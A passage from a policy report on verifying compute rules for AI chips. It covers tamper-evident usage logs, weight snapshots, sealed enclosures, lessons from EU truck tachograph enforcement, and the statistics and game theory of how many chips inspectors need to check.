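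This method is harder to use on a chip that sends no reports. Crosby and Wallach warn that if the keeper of the log knows nobody will audit an entry, it can change that entry undetected, so in their design auditors receive a new root after every entry. A chip with the usage allowance could send roots less often, by adding its latest root to each licence request. At two requests a day, the fleet of 100,000 chips would send 6.4 MB of roots daily, a small addition to the 2 GB of nonces. The roots would reveal nothing about what the chips had done, but an operator could no longer rewrite anything more than half a day old undetected.

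### Restoring an old copy

Instead of altering entries, an operator could replace the whole log with last month's copy, in which every hash and code is genuine. A counter that only goes up exposes the switch, as *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) explains. Each time the stored data changes, the processor raises the counter and signs its new value together with a hash of the data. If the copy was signed with the number 812 and the counter is now at 840, the copy is out of date.

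Without such a counter, the device may be unable to detect the switch. *Rollbaccine* (2025) describes an attacker who crashes a machine, restores an old copy of its disk and restarts it. The software can't distinguish this from an ordinary crash. In one example, a program stores the number of failed password attempts on disk, and the attacker gets unlimited guesses by restoring the old copy each time before reaching the limit. An operator could reset a chip's usage total in the same way.

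Good counters are hard to build. *CRISP* (2024) reports that those in Intel's SGX and in the security chips of ordinary computers are slow and wear out quickly, while a type found in some flash storage lasts much longer. *ROTE* proposes that several machines track each other's state, so an attacker would have to reset all of them. This would protect a cloud customer better than a regulator, because one operator may own all 1,000 chips at a site and could reset them together.

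### Shavit's snapshots of model weights

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, applied logging to AI training. A model's weights are the numbers that it learns in training. While training is under way, each chip holds an up-to-date share of them in its memory. Shavit proposed that the chip's firmware occasionally record that share:

1. At a random moment, the firmware briefly freezes the chip and copies the weights to the operator's own storage.
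2. It calculates their hash and keeps it on the chip, in memory that only the firmware can change.
3. Months later, an inspector reads the hash and asks the operator for the matching weights. No other weights will fit.
4. The operator also supplies a transcript of the training, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. The two sides check that this training would have produced the weights, using a method that keeps the data hidden from the inspector.
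5. The inspector can then establish whether the training broke the rules.

The chip has to take snapshots at random times because an operator who knew the times in advance could swap in harmless weights. Shavit's calculations assume an average of one snapshot every ten days. The chance that a chip has recorded at least one snapshot after *t* days of training is then 1 − e<sup>−t/10</sup>, which is about 10% after one day, 63% after ten and 95% after 30.

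In Shavit's proposal, inspectors would also examine the chip for damage rather than rely on firmware alone. Other problems remained open. Firmware can't easily distinguish AI training from climate modelling, so some chips would need exemptions. Repeating a training run also doesn't give exactly the same weights, so the check would have to allow for small differences.

Three years later this is still a proposal, and Ansari rates it as no closer to use than on-chip metering. There has been more progress in checking how operators use finished models. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) explains how a verifier who knows the type of hardware, the exact weights and a few other settings can reproduce a model's outputs bit for bit. If the operator logs those settings, the verifier can recompute the outputs and treat any mismatch as evidence of false reporting.

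Some researchers propose keeping the log outside the chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests tamper-evident taps on the network cables, which would log random samples of the data entering and leaving each AI chip. Cankaya and colleagues would put taps where a data centre connects to the outside world. The regulator would receive only hashes of the traffic, while the operator kept the data and produced it on request. Optical splitters would let each side check the other's equipment, so they would not need a processor that both trusted. These taps would not rely on the chip maker's firmware, but they would miss secret work whose results stayed in the building. Nobody has built the device yet.

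### flexHEG's sealed recorder

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) assigns recording to flexHEG's guarantee processor, a second processor sealed in with each AI chip. In the strongest version, all data and instructions entering or leaving the chip pass through this processor. One way to build that version is to replace the chip's network card with the guarantee processor. The processor is simple enough for its maker to publish the whole design, so outsiders could look for backdoors.

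Its logging mode follows Shavit. The device takes snapshots of the AI chip's memory at random times and stores their hashes in hardware. In an audit, the developer supplies the full snapshots, with the code and data that explain how one led to the next. Petrie and Aarne expect such audits to take skilled engineers a lot of time and to expose sensitive information. They suggest limiting the exposure by either keeping the log on site, like an aircraft's black box, for use only after an incident, or giving the regulator access after a delay, when the secrets are less valuable.

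Investigators could also reanalyze old logs as their tools improve. An operator who disguised a training run well enough to avoid detection at first would still risk being caught later. Attestation provides much less of this deterrent, because a list of firmware measurements contains little for later investigators to re-examine.

The enclosure protects both processors, and Petrie and Aarne describe three kinds:

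- **Tamper-evident.** This kind probably needs no battery, and it is good enough for checking past use.
- **Key in the wall.** The device calculates its secret key from tiny electrical variations in the enclosure itself. Cutting into the wall changes them, so the key is lost. Calculating the key can take seconds, however, which may be too slow to stop some attacks.
- **Tamper-responsive.** Sensors, such as a mesh of fine conductors, detect a break-in and trigger the deletion of the keys. A battery keeps them working when the power is off. The response can also destroy the AI chip, for example with a surge of voltage.

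A rule about future use needs the third kind with the destructive response, because otherwise an operator who no longer cared about getting caught could break the enclosure and keep computing. Petrie and colleagues would keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

Such enclosures already protect small cryptographic processors. Petrie and Aarne found four products with the highest US security rating and no public reports of anyone breaking them, although someone broke an older IBM device. But they think a nation state could probably defeat the best enclosures available. AI chips are harder to enclose because they give off up to 1,200 watts of heat, and the enclosure has to let that heat out without giving an attacker a way in. A company called TamperSec is developing enclosures for AI chips, according to a recruitment post by jonathan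 h.

### How much storage a log needs

A simple usage log needs very little storage. If a chip writes one entry an hour, containing the time, the chip's ID, its operation count, a hash and an authentication code, each entry takes 96 bytes and the log grows by about 0.84 MB a year.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that a list of the programs each chip runs would grow by about 10 KB a second. Weight snapshots would take more space. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so a snapshot every ten days could take up to 2.9 TB a year, though the hashes that stay on the chip would need only about 1.2 KB.

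| Log | Per chip per year | 100,000 chips per year | What it could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly usage | 0.84 MB | 84 GB | How much the chip computed |
| Programs run | 315 GB | 32 PB | Which operations it performed |
| Weight snapshots | Up to 2.9 TB | Up to 292 PB | Which model was in its memory |
| Hashes of the snapshots | 1.2 KB | 117 MB | Whether the operator's copies are genuine |

Storing the snapshots would cost the operator about €5 million a year, or €52 per chip, at the early 2026 price Cankaya and colleagues give of €500 for a 28 TB disk. Even for the largest log, storage is therefore probably a smaller obstacle than the interruptions to training and the effort of analysing the snapshots. An hourly usage log would avoid both of those problems and be enough to check the usage allowance, but it couldn't show whether a busy chip was training a forbidden model or answering customers'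 questions.

### What a missing log means

Inspectors will sometimes find a log that is blank, wiped or broken, and AI chips fail often enough to make innocent explanations plausible. Cankaya and colleagues use data from Meta's training of Llama 3, in which 16,384 H100 chips suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one failure per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, a fleet of 100,000 chips would have about 48 failures a day, or 17,500 a year.

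Most failures would leave the log intact, but suppose, for illustration, that one in 50 destroys it. Without tampering, the fleet would then lose about 350 logs a year, and chance would move that total up or down by nearly 40. If an operator wiped another 1,000 logs to hide a secret project, the regulator would notice the excess, though it couldn't tell from the count which chips were involved. If the operator wiped only 32, the total would look normal, yet 32 chips are enough to reach the strict threshold in MIRI's proposed treaty within a year.

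The state of the log gives some further clues:

| What the inspector finds | Innocent explanation | Suspicious explanation | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank log | The chip was never used | Somebody disabled the recorder | Licences issued for that chip |
| Wiped keys | A dead battery or faulty sensor | Somebody opened the enclosure | Physical examination |
| Damaged last entry | The power failed during writing | Somebody interrupted the recorder | Other machines' records of a power cut |
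| Broken link in the middle | A storage fault | Somebody altered an entry | A second copy of the log |
| Old copy | Staff restored a backup after a crash | Somebody hid recent entries | Repair records from the time |

In Schneier and Kelsey's design, the device registers the log with the regulator at the start, and if it gets no confirmation, it records that fact and closes the log. An operator therefore can't delete everything and claim that a communications failure prevented the log from starting. The device also writes a special last entry when it closes a log normally, so an inspector can tell if somebody has cut off the end.

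Wiping keys when somebody opens the enclosure prevents forgery, but it could also help an operator destroy evidence. If the log is encrypted with a key that only the device holds, the operator can make it unreadable by setting off the sensors on purpose. With Schneier and Kelsey's keys, the regulator can still read the old entries by recalculating the keys from the first one. The entries must also survive, so the device should keep a copy outside the enclosure.

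Petrie and Aarne suggest that each device frequently send an "all OK" signal, and that somebody investigate when it stops. A weekly signal would date the loss of a log to within a week, instead of leaving the whole period since the last inspection in doubt. The chip would then have to send messages, though they need not contain anything about its work.

Shavit compares the checks to a financial audit, in which refusing to cooperate is itself a sign of guilt. That inference seems right for an operator who won't hand over a chip or the weights that match a hash. It would be unfair to an operator who promptly reports a failure and lets inspectors examine the chip, since some chips will always lose their logs without any wrongdoing.

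A regulator could count any missing period as full use, which would avoid having to decide who is guilty. With yearly inspections, 350 lost logs would leave an average of about half a year unaccounted for each, so the rule would count at most 175 chip-years against an honest operator, or 0.175% of the fleet's capacity. Wiping a log would then not help an operator stay within its usage allowance. The rule would not deter a developer who wanted to hide a forbidden training run, because destroying the evidence would be worth losing some allowance.

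## What have EU truck tachographs shown about logs inspected on demand?

The European Union has decades of experience with a sealed log that its owner may want to falsify. A tachograph is a device in the cab of a truck or coach that records when the vehicle moved, how fast it went and who was driving. It doesn't stream this data to the authorities, who read it when they stop the vehicle or visit the company that runs it.

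The log helps enforce limits on driving time, which exist partly to keep exhausted drivers off the road. According to the European Commission's *Social rules in road transport* (2024), drivers may normally drive for nine hours a day and at most 56 hours a week, and must take a 45-minute break after four and a half hours of driving. Companies have a reason to break these limits, because staff account for 30–40% of their operating costs, according to the Commission's *Impact Assessment on measures enhancing the effectiveness and efficiency of the tachograph* (2011).

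The same assessment counted about six million vehicles with tachographs at the end of 2010. They belonged to some 600,000 haulage companies and 330,000 passenger carriers, and in almost every EU country at least 80% of the hauliers had fewer than ten employees. Since 1 July 2026, vans over 2.5 tonnes in cross-border transport have also needed tachographs, according to the European Labour Authority's *Driving and rest rules and compulsory tachographs apply to light commercial vehicles*.

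### The recorder, its cards and its seals

A motion sensor at the gearbox sends an encrypted signal to the recorder in the cab. *Regulation (EU) No 165/2014*, the main law on tachographs, requires a digital recorder to store distance, speed, time, the driver's identity and activity, repairs and calibrations, and the vehicle's position at certain points. The recorder also logs "events", meaning abnormal operation that may come from attempted fraud, and keeps them separate from ordinary faults.

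Four kinds of smart card control who can do what:

| Card | Holder | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Driver card | One named driver | Identifies the driver and stores the driver's activity |
| Company card | Transport company | Displays, downloads and prints the company's own data |
| Control card | Enforcement authority | Reads the recorder and the driver cards |
| Workshop card | Staff of an approved workshop | Activates, tests and calibrates the recorder |

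The driver card holds its own copy of the driver's activity, so anyone who altered a past day's data in the recorder would also have to alter the card.

Only approved workshops and vehicle manufacturers may install or repair a tachograph. They seal it and its connection to the gearbox, and a workshop must inspect it at least every two years. The inspector checks that the seals are intact, looks for devices that could falsify the data, and measures the tyres, because the wrong size would distort the recorded distance.

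The law also covers innocent damage. If a mechanic has to break a seal during a repair, the truck must carry a written statement of the time and reason, and a workshop must replace the seal within seven days. A driver with a broken seal is therefore in a much weaker position without that statement. A regulator could apply the same rule to AI chips with damaged enclosures or missing logs.

### One roadside check

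A check on a truck with a recent tachograph might go like this:

1. As the truck approaches, a police reader requests its warning data by radio. The reply reports that the motion sensor has disagreed with another source, such as the satellite position.
2. An officer stops the truck and inserts a control card, which opens the records in the recorder and on the driver's card.
3. The officer compares the recorded driving and rest periods with the positions and speeds. Tampering often leaves oddities in the data, such as impossibly sharp braking.
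4. The officer examines the seals. Devices attached to the sensor are hard to see at the roadside, so the officer may ask an approved workshop to look for them.
5. If the evidence holds up, the authorities can fine the driver or the company, and in some countries they can keep the truck off the road.

In November 2026, Danish police fined the driver of a German-registered truck 108,000 kroner (about €14,500) during a three-day operation at the port of Rødbyhavn, according to Transport Online's *Illegale tachograaf en zestien ritten zonder chauffeurskaart kosten chauffeur 14.500 euro* (2026). The truck had an illegal tachograph, and the driver had made sixteen trips without inserting a driver card. Without a record of earlier trips, the police could have caught only the last of the sixteen.

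Officials also check records at company premises, where they can compare many drivers over a longer period. Companies must keep paper records and printouts for at least a year and hand them over on request, along with the data they have downloaded.

### Article 9: a short answer to a passing request

The first step of the roadside check relies on Article 9 of the European Union's regulation, which requires newer tachographs to communicate with the authorities while the truck is moving. The tachograph sends them data only when their equipment requests it, and the connection must let each side verify the other.

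The reply covers twelve items. Most are signs of tampering or misuse: the latest attempt to breach the device's security, the longest interruption to its power supply, sensor faults, errors or conflicts in the motion data, driving without a valid card, and inserting a card while driving. The others are changes to the clock, the dates of the last two calibrations, the registration number, the recorded speed, and whether the driver has exceeded the maximum driving time. An officer with a speed gun could compare the recorded speed with the truck's actual speed, and a large mismatch would show that something is wrong with the tachograph.

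The reply doesn't include the truck's route or the driver's full working history. The authorities may keep the data only while the roadside check lasts, and must delete it within three hours unless it suggests manipulation or misuse. If it does, but they then check the truck and find nothing wrong, they must delete it. They can share it only with other authorities that enforce driving and rest times, and with courts in a pending case. Companies must tell their drivers that remote checks are possible.

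Article 9 also forbids automatic fines. The remote data can lead to a roadside check, but an officer has to find the violation there. This seems wise, because most warning signs can have innocent explanations. A long power interruption, for example, may mean only that somebody replaced the battery.

These privacy limits have loosened. In 2020 the EU added excessive driving time to the list of warning signs, so a system meant to find suspicious tachographs now also reports a driver's offence. The same amendment required recorders to store the truck's position at every border crossing and whenever it loads or unloads, in addition to the start and end of the working day and every three hours of driving. According to the European Commission, the newer devices also help to enforce rules on foreign hauliers and on workers sent abroad. Each addition has a reasonable purpose, but a chip owner who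 accepted a short list of warning signs could expect similar requests to lengthen it.

EU countries had until August 2024 to equip their authorities for remote reading, but the law requires this only "to an appropriate extent" and sets no minimum number of readers. In 2021–2022, only 2% of the vehicles that officers stopped had a smart tachograph, the generation that introduced remote reading. Authorities had 8,336 devices for analysing tachograph records, down from about 13,000 in the previous two years, and Romania and Slovenia reported none. Of the 60,040 officers involved in checks, 17,081 were trained to read digital records. The official table doesn't list remote readers separately, so it doesn't show how many police forces could read tachographs remotely under Article 9.

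Smart tachographs have become more common since then because trucks that work abroad had to replace older models by 2025, though trucks that stay in their own country can keep theirs.

### Why the offence figures can't give an evasion rate

In 2011, after 25 years of tachographs, the European Commission said that "Quantitative historical data on frauds are not available." Its best figure came from 2007–2008, when countries reported about 300,000 offences involving recording equipment in nine million roadside checks, or about 3%. European police and inspection groups told the Commission that British officers found fraud or manipulation in 10–20% of their checks.

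British checks found fraud at three to six times the average European rate, but this does not necessarily mean that British drivers were that much more dishonest. A study that the assessment cites found that 258 well-trained and fully equipped officers carried out most British checks, while France used 3,500 officers and Germany 5,937. The British officers may have been better at choosing which trucks to stop or at recognising fraud.

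Both skills affect the figures. Suppose 2,000 of a country's 100,000 trucks, or 2%, have a manipulated tachograph. If officers stop 1,000 trucks that look suspicious and find manipulated tachographs in 150, applying that 15% rate to the whole fleet would give 15,000, more than seven times the real number. If they instead stopped 1,000 trucks at random, about 20 would have manipulated tachographs. Officers who recognised only half of these would report a rate of 1%, which would give 1,000 for the whole fleet, half the real number. The published totals contain both kinds of error, and nobody knows how large either one is.

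The assessment warned against extrapolating from checked vehicles to the whole fleet. For its own calculations, it assumed that 2% of the fleet was breaking the tachograph rules, a figure it called conservative. It put that at 45,000 vehicles, although 2% of all six million vehicles would be 120,000.

One vehicle can also account for many offences. On 3 November 2026, Austrian police stopped a truck driver and found 34 offences, along with signs that somebody had manipulated the driving records, according to Transport Online's *Poolse vrachtwagenchauffeur betrapt op manipulatie tachograaf* (2026). In a total like the Commission's, that driver could count as much as 34 drivers with one offence each.

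The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2024) gives the latest EU-wide figures, which cover 2021 and 2022. Officers checked 3.56 million vehicles at the roadside and found about 1.53 million offences of all kinds. About 6% of these involved manipulation or misuse of the tachograph, and another 6% involved tachographs that didn't work properly.

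| | 2007–2008 | 2021–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Roadside checks | About 9 million | 3.56 million vehicles |
| Recording-equipment offences at the roadside | About 300,000 | About 180,000 |
| Offences per 100 checks | About 3 | About 5 |
| Of which manipulation or misuse | Not separated | About 2.6 |

The rise from 3 to 5 doesn't show that cheating increased, because police may have chosen their targets better and the countries reported their data in a different format.

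Offence rates differ too much between countries for drivers' behaviour to explain. Greek officers found 11.5 offences of all kinds for every 100 working days they checked at the roadside, while officers in neighbouring Bulgaria found 0.24. Slovenia's roadside rate rose from 2.69 to 44.67 in two years. Latvia had the lowest overall rate, 0.08, largely because data are missing. It did 71% of its checks at company premises but reported no offences from them, which lowered its overall rate. Its roadside rate was 0.27.

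Where officials check also affects how many offences they find. At company premises, they found 192,810 recording-equipment offences in 2021–2022, up from 26,926 in the previous two years, although the number of working days they examined rose by only about 15%. Part of the increase probably came from the Netherlands, which moved most of its checks from the roadside to company premises. Recording equipment accounted for 53% of the offences that Dutch officials found there.

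The European Commission wants fewer "clean" checks, in which officers find nothing wrong. That makes sense if the aim is to catch as many offenders as possible, because a clean check wastes an officer's time and delays an honest driver. But to estimate the evasion rate, officers need to check vehicles at random and count the clean checks too. Remote reading will probably raise the share of stops that uncover fraud and make the statistics even less representative of ordinary trucks. A chip regulator that used warning signals to choose its inspections would have the same problem, so it would need to reserve some inspections for chips that had raised no suspicion.

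### How people cheat, and what the EU changed

**Seals** are useful only if inspectors can trust them. In 2011 the EU had no minimum standard for tachograph seals, and the European Commission found that some were fragile or easy to forge. People could buy fakes online. Some operators put seals on new devices that didn't need them, because they expected officers who didn't know the rules to fine them for a missing seal. The Commission called for common seal standards in a policy paper published with its proposal for a new law (European Commission, 2011).

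Motion sensors were another weak point. If the sensor signals that a moving truck is standing still, the recorder stores a rest period that never happened, and the cryptography protecting the log preserves the false entry. Police and inspection groups estimated that this kind of interference made up about 30% of tachograph offences, and some companies openly sold devices for it. The 2014 regulation banned the sale of such devices and provided for satellite positioning as a second source of motion data, so anyone who falsifies the gearbox sensor's signal now also has to deal with a satellite signal that contradicts it. Police still find sensor tampering. In November 2026, Newpost.gr's *Συνελήφθη οδηγός φορτηγού στην Ελευσίνα για επέμβαση στον ταχογράφο* (2026) reported the arrest of a truck driver in Elefsina, near Athens, for interfering with the vehicle's motion sensing.

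**Driver cards** accounted for about 40% of tachograph fraud, according to the same groups. Some drivers falsely reported a card lost or stolen to get another one, sometimes from a different country. Others borrowed an absent colleague's card, so the tachograph recorded part of a long shift as the colleague's. Countries were supposed to exchange data on cards, but in 2011 Portugal and Denmark had not joined the shared system and Lithuania answered fewer than 70% of requests. An authority must now check electronically that an applicant doesn't already hold a valid card, which makes duplicates harder to get but can't prevent borrowing. Transport Online's *Ernstige tachograaffraude bij transportcontrole Den Haag* (2026) reports that in October 2026 officials in The Hague caught a driver using another person's card.

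**Workshops** can undermine all the other safeguards, because they hold the seals and the calibration cards. By one estimate, about 30% of the workshops that serviced the older paper-based tachographs had been involved in fraud, and authorities tried to exclude these when they approved workshops for digital devices. The 2011 assessment highlighted the risk from transport companies that owned the workshops that calibrated their trucks, and noted that ordinary audits rarely caught dishonest workshops. As a better check, Dutch inspectors sometimes turned up just after a workshop had calibrated a truck and asked it to repeat the calibration, so that they could compare the two results.

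The law now requires unannounced technical audits of at least 10% of approved workshops each year. Workshop cards are valid for at most a year, and a 2024 amendment requires countries to publish lists of approved workshops and the cards they hold. Countries must also prevent conflicts of interest between workshops and transport companies, though the law doesn't ban a company from owning its workshop.

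Penalties, like checks, varied widely between countries. The 2011 assessment found that fines for the most serious offences ranged from about €58 in Malta to €5,000 or more in countries such as Austria and Germany. According to the European Parliament's summary of the 2011 proposal, the Commission wanted each country to apply its highest category of penalty to very serious tachograph offences and to train its officers properly.

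Improved tachographs take years to replace older ones. New vehicles have had to carry digital tachographs since May 2006, yet 12% of the vehicles that officers stopped in 2021–2022 still had the older kind, which records on a paper disc. The assessment warned that the law on digital tachographs had no way to keep up with progress in codebreaking, and that some of the prescribed encryption had fallen below the level required for new certificates. AI chips wear out or become obsolete faster than trucks, but a regulator would still have to accept several generations of log at once.

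Nobody can say how much these reforms have reduced cheating, because there was no reliable figure for it beforehand, but they certainly haven't ended it. In another case from November 2026, Spanish police arrested two truck drivers on suspicion of falsifying records after finding a tampered tachograph near Cartagena, according to The Leader's *Two drivers arrested over tampered tachograph on AP-7 near Cartagena* (2026).

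### Would it work for AI chips?

EU officers stopped about 1.8 million vehicles a year in 2021–2022, whereas a chip regulator could visit all 100 sites of the 100,000-chip fleet every month with 1,200 visits a year. Checks at company premises are the closer model for a data centre. They found 3.8 offences per 100 working days examined, compared with 2.1 at the roadside, and the European Commission concluded that they are more efficient. Some of the difference may come from which companies were chosen for checks, but officials at premises also have more time and more records to compare.

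Tachographs are easier to check in other ways, because trucks have to use public roads, where police can stop them without warning and see that they are moving. Chips run inside their operator's buildings. They could still have their own version of Article 9. The reply might include the last attempt to open the enclosure, the longest power interruption, any changes to the clock and the date of the last repair. A regulator could use this information to choose which sites to inspect, without learning anything about what the chips had computed. But a chip's reply would pass through the operator's network unless inspectors brought a reader into the building, whereas a truck's reply goes straight to the police by radio.

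The tachograph also measures the truck's motion in two independent ways, from the gearbox and from satellites that the haulier doesn't run. An AI chip's count of its own operations has no equally simple second measurement to check it against. Electricity use is a possible substitute, but it doesn't translate directly into a number of operations.

Since the 1980s, the EU has also built up approved workshops, card registers, testing laboratories and tens of thousands of officers. In 2011 the European Commission put the administrative burden of the driving-time rules at €2.7 billion a year, or about €450 per vehicle. AI chips have no equivalent of the approved workshop. Dozens of chips in the fleet of 100,000 would fail on a typical day, and the technicians who dealt with them would normally work for the operator. The Commission worried about the same arrangement when hauliers owned their workshops.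 A regulator could require independent repairers for any job that involved opening a sealed enclosure, and could have some of their work repeated, as the Dutch do.

An AI developer would probably also be harder to catch and deter than a small haulier. EU law requires testers to confirm that people with publicly available knowledge can't exploit known flaws in a tachograph. That standard may be sensible for a haulier with nine employees, which would probably have to buy a cheating device from somebody else. Police can buy the same device and learn to recognise it. An AI developer could hire specialists to find a new flaw and keep it secret, and a fine of €14,500 would be too small to deter it.

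Road safety can also tolerate more evasion than rules on AI chips can. If 2% of trucks had manipulated tachographs, most drivers would still be getting their rest. In the fleet of AI chips, 2% would be 2,000 chips, which running at full speed would reach the strict training threshold in MIRI's proposed treaty in about six days.

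## How many chips must be inspected, and what would the results prove?

Tachograph figures can't give an evasion rate because officers choose suspicious trucks to inspect and nobody knows how much fraud they miss. A chip regulator could avoid the first problem by choosing chips at random, and reduce the second by measuring how often its tests miss tampering. It could then calculate how many chips to inspect.

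### The chance of finding at least one violation

The calculation depends on three numbers: the evasion rate *p*, the probability *d* that the test detects a violation in a chip that evades the rules, and the number of chips inspected, *n*.

1. A chip picked at random is escaping the rule with probability *p*.
2. One inspection therefore finds a violation with probability *pd*, and finds nothing with probability 1 − *pd*.
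3. The chance that all *n* inspections find nothing is (1 − *pd*)<sup>*n*</sup>.
4. In every other case, the inspectors find at least one violation:

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − *pd*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If 1% of chips are escaping the rules and the test is perfect, inspecting 299 chips gives a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. If the test detects only half of the violations among the chips inspected, the regulator needs to inspect 598 for the same chance.

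| Evasion rate | Perfect test | Test that catches half | Test that catches one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 | 598 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 2,995 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 | 29,956 |

The size of the fleet hardly matters as long as the sample is a small part of it, so 299 inspections would be enough for either 100,000 or a million chips. The number of inspections depends mainly on how small a violation the regulator needs to find. As noted earlier, 32 chips could reach the strict threshold in MIRI's proposed treaty within a year. Those chips would be 0.032% of a fleet of 100,000, and even with a perfect test, the regulator would have to inspect about 9,000 chips for a 95% chance of finding at least one of them.

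*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) makes a similar estimate for the whole world. It assumes that a serious violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 chips running for a year, out of 2.5 billion chips worldwide, a deliberately high figure. A 90% chance of detection would require 58,000 to 580,000 examinations a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the number of high-performance AI chips in the low millions. Even if that number grew to 10 million, about 2,300 perfect tests would give a 90% chance of finding a 10,000-chip violation.

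A regulator with weak tests can also combine them. Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that every verification tool is imperfect and that regulators will often need combinations that cover each other's weaknesses. Two independent tests that each catch half of all violations would together catch three quarters, cutting the sample from 598 chips to 398. The second test adds nothing if it misses the same kinds of tampering as the first.

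### What a clean sample proves

If inspectors run *n* tests and find no violations, they can be 95% confident that the evasion rate is below about 3/*n*, assuming the tests never miss a violation. This is called the rule of three. For example, 300 clean tests put the rate below about 1%. The 95% means that if the true rate were 1% or more, at most about one such sample in 20 would come out clean. The 3 comes from setting the chance of a clean sample, (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, to 5%, where *p* is the evasion rate. For small *p*, this chance is close to e<sup>−*pn*</sup>, and e<sup>−3</sup> is about 0.05.

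With an imperfect test, the limit becomes 3/(*nd*), where *n* is the number of chips inspected and *d* is the share of violations the test catches. If the test catches half of all violations, 300 clean results show only that the violation rate is below 2%. If it catches a tenth, they show only that the rate is below 10%. Even the 1% limit from a perfect test allows for up to 1,000 escaping chips in the fleet, more than 30 times the number needed for the secret training run.

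Inspecting more chips doesn't help if the test can't detect the violation, as a recent smuggling case shows. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* that smugglers put thousands of non-working replica servers in warehouses where a Southeast Asian company was supposedly storing real ones, and that the real servers, with their restricted AI chips, had already gone to China. The smugglers allegedly moved serial-number stickers onto some of the replicas. They allegedly used the replicas for an audit by the manufacturer in August 2025 and later for an inspection by the US Department of Commerce.

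The manufacturer was Super Micro, which is not a defendant. *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of the three accused men pleaded guilty in October, while the company's co-founder has pleaded not guilty. If the allegations are true, an auditor could have compared the stickers on every server in the warehouse with a list and found nothing wrong.

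### When all the violations are at one site

The formula assumes that the regulator samples from the whole fleet. Inspectors would prefer to visit a few sites and test many chips at each, because travel is expensive. But an operator is likely to keep its escaping chips together, since a secret training run needs fast links between them.

Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 chips are escaping, all at one of the 100 sites. Inspectors who visit ten sites at random have a 10% chance of visiting that site, however many chips they test at each. The table compares two ways of using 300 perfect tests.

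| Where the 1,000 escaping chips are | 30 chips at each of ten random sites | Three chips at each of 100 sites |
|---|---|---|
| Ten at every site | 95% | 95% |
| 200 at each of five sites | 42% | 96% |
| All at one site | 10% | 100% |

Spreading the tests over every site is at least as good in all three cases, but it takes ten times as many visits. A simple random sample of 299 chips would take nearly as many, because it would include chips from about 95 of the 100 sites on average.

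Repeated visits help if the violation lasts. If inspectors choose ten of the 100 sites at random each month, their chance of reaching the one bad site is 72% after a year and passes 95% after 29 months. They could cover all 100 sites in ten months by never repeating a visit, but an operator would then know that inspectors wouldn't return to a site until the next cycle. They would do better to leave every site some chance of another visit the following month.

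### Catching offenders and measuring evasion

Inspectors catch the most offenders by checking where they suspect cheating, but only random checks can measure the evasion rate. A regulator can do both if it keeps the two sets of results separate.

Suppose 2,000 chips in the fleet have shown a warning sign, such as a long power interruption, and 400 of the 1,000 escaping chips are among them. If inspectors test 300 of these 2,000 without error, they will find about 60 violations. Testing 300 chips from across the whole fleet would find about three. The 20% of inspections that find a violation in the first case can't be used to estimate how many chips escaped without a warning sign, which in this example is 600.

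If inspectors also test 300 random chips from the other 98,000, they will find about two violations. The regulator can then multiply each group's violation rate by its size. This gives 400 escaping chips among the 2,000 (20 per cent) and about 650 among the 98,000 (two in 300), for a total of about 1,050, which is close to the true number. The estimate is still rough, because two violations in 300 tests are consistent with anything from about 80 to 2,300 escaping chips in the larger group. The method also works only if inspectors choose randomly within each group, so they can't test the 300 most suspicious of the 2,000 and treat them as typical.

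### How many inspections would deter an operator?

A regulator might not need a 95% chance of catching a violation if a lower chance would deter operators from cheating. Game theorists study this as an inspection game, in which an inspector with limited resources faces someone who may break a rule and expects inspections. In 1962, Melvin Dresher analysed an arms control version at the RAND Corporation, in which the inspector has a few inspections to use over a larger number of periods and the opponent chooses when to cheat. Rudolf Avenhaus, Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir later surveyed the field in the *Handbook of Game Theory*.

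A simple example has one regulator, one operator and invented payoffs. An inspection costs the regulator $1 million and always stops any cheating. Undetected cheating earns the operator $20 million and does $50 million of harm. An operator who gets caught loses $180 million.

| | Operator complies | Operator cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Regulator inspects** | Regulator −1, operator 0 | Regulator −1, operator −180 |
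| **Regulator stays away** | Regulator 0, operator 0 | Regulator −50, operator +20 |

Neither side can settle on a fixed choice. If the regulator always inspects, the operator complies and the inspections seem a waste of money. If the regulator therefore stops, the operator cheats. So the regulator has to be unpredictable. If it inspects with probability *q*, cheating earns the operator on average

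20(1 − *q*) − 180*q* = 20 − 200*q*

The operator's expected gain from breaking the rules is zero when the chance of inspection, *q*, is 10%. If the operator expects inspections more often than that, it does better to comply. If the test catches only half of all violations, the regulator has to inspect more than 20% of the time.

If neither side commits in advance, then in equilibrium the regulator inspects 10% of the time and the operator cheats 2% of the time. At that rate of cheating, the average harm from not inspecting is 1, the same as the cost of an inspection. A regulator that can publicly commit to inspecting slightly more than 10% of the time does better, because the operator then has no reason to cheat. It should announce the rate but keep the inspection dates secret.

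The result depends heavily on the penalty. If a secret model were worth $2 billion to the operator and the penalty stayed at $180 million, the regulator would have to inspect about 92% of the time. For a frontier developer, bigger penalties, such as losing the right to buy chips, may therefore matter more than extra inspections.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* applies the same reasoning to treaties: cheating isn't worthwhile when the chance of being caught, multiplied by the resulting loss, exceeds the expected gain. A state must evade every check to stay hidden, so even weak checks add up. A 5% chance of detection each month becomes 46% over a year. But the draft also warns that deterrence weakens if a cheater can pass off a failed check as a malfunction, and that an agreement will collapse if inspectors treat every malfunction as cheating. It recommends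 that both sides agree in advance on how to investigate failed checks. In the example, if the operator could pass off half of its failed checks as malfunctions, the regulator would have to inspect twice as often.

### What nuclear inspectors do

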